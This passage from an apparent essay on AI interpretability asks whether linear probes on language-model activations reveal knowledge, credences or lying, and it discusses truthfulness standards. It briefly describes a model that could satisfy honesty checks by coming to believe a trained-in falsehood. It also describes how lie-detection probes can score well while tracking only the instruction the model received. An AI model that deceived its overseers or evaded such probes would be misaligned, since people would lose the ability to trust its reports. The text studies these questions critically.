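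In a test of three models on about 1,700 questions, a linear probe trained on other labelled questions found, on average, 40% more knowledge than the best method based on outputs. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that activations contain information about correct answers that outputs don't reveal. But the definition leaves out most of what separates knowledge from other targets. Suppose the scores are credences, and the correct answer gets 0.05 while each of many wrong answers gets 0.01. The model counts as knowing the answer perfectly, although it considers that answer very unlikely. The probe also learned from labels, so its ranking may not be the model's own.

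Other papers define knowledge by its causal role or set aside whether models have it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have "tacit knowledge", an idea it takes from the philosopher Martin Davies and treats as a structure that helps cause and explain what the models do. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs or knowledge as people do and asks only whether the confidence of their statements fits the evidence available to them. For example, a model that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data makes an unjustified claim, even if the package does arrive that day.

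*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea of luck to systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. It concludes that such successes aren't knowledge in any robust sense. That doesn't always follow, because an expert can use a reliable method and describe it badly. To show that a success was lucky, researchers would have to examine what process produced the action and whether that process would also work in similar cases.

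For a single decision, it doesn't matter whether a true belief is lucky. If a compound is toxic, a correct warning protects people however the model arrived at it. Knowledge matters more to someone who will keep asking questions. The model that was right by luck about the director's country will be wrong about her city. A probe that could distinguish recall of a reliable source from guessing would help such a user, even though it couldn't guarantee knowledge.

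### The case for judging by truth alone

Evans and colleagues argue that standards for AI systems should focus on truthfulness rather than honesty. People can then check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. Requiring only honesty also leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for saying something false can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. A perfect belief probe would then find no mismatch between what the system says and what it believes.

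Because nobody knows the truth about everything, Evans and colleagues propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A credence probe could help enforce this standard. If a system asserts a claim but gives it a credence of only 0.2, that is good evidence that the system could have recognised the claim as likely to be false. But a high credence wouldn't show that the system had met the standard, since the system might have been careless or deluded.

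A sceptic could argue that accuracy against labels is the only testable target. Researchers have answer keys for many factual questions but none for a model's credences, so two people who disagree about a credence may have no way to settle it. Gekhman and colleagues similarly count a clear computational procedure among the advantages of their definition of knowledge. The sceptic is right about fact-checking tools used on questions like those in their test sets, because a user who wants correct answers has no reason to prefer a probe that reproduces the model's mistakes.

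The argument is weaker for other uses. Researchers can use labels to test a probe's accuracy only where people have the answers. If they apply the result to an untested compound, they are assuming that the probe is accurate there too, and they can't check that with the same labels. Researchers can also test claims about belief, though less directly, by checking how the model acts. In the earlier example of a trip to the Australian parliament, a belief probe should predict the model's choice of destination better than a truth probe would.

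Labels can also stand for the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained to tell whether a model received an honest or a deceptive instruction. If a model lies at rate $d_h$ under honest instructions and $d_d$ under deceptive ones, and both are equally common, the instruction matches whether the model lied at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right]$$

With lying rates of 2% and 70% under the two instructions, a probe that detected only the instruction would appear to detect lies with 84% accuracy. A control test inserted responses that made no claim about the value in question, so whether the model was lying could not vary, and the probes could still tell the instructions apart. A high score against labels doesn't show that a probe measures lying if the probe could have reached that score by detecting the instruction.
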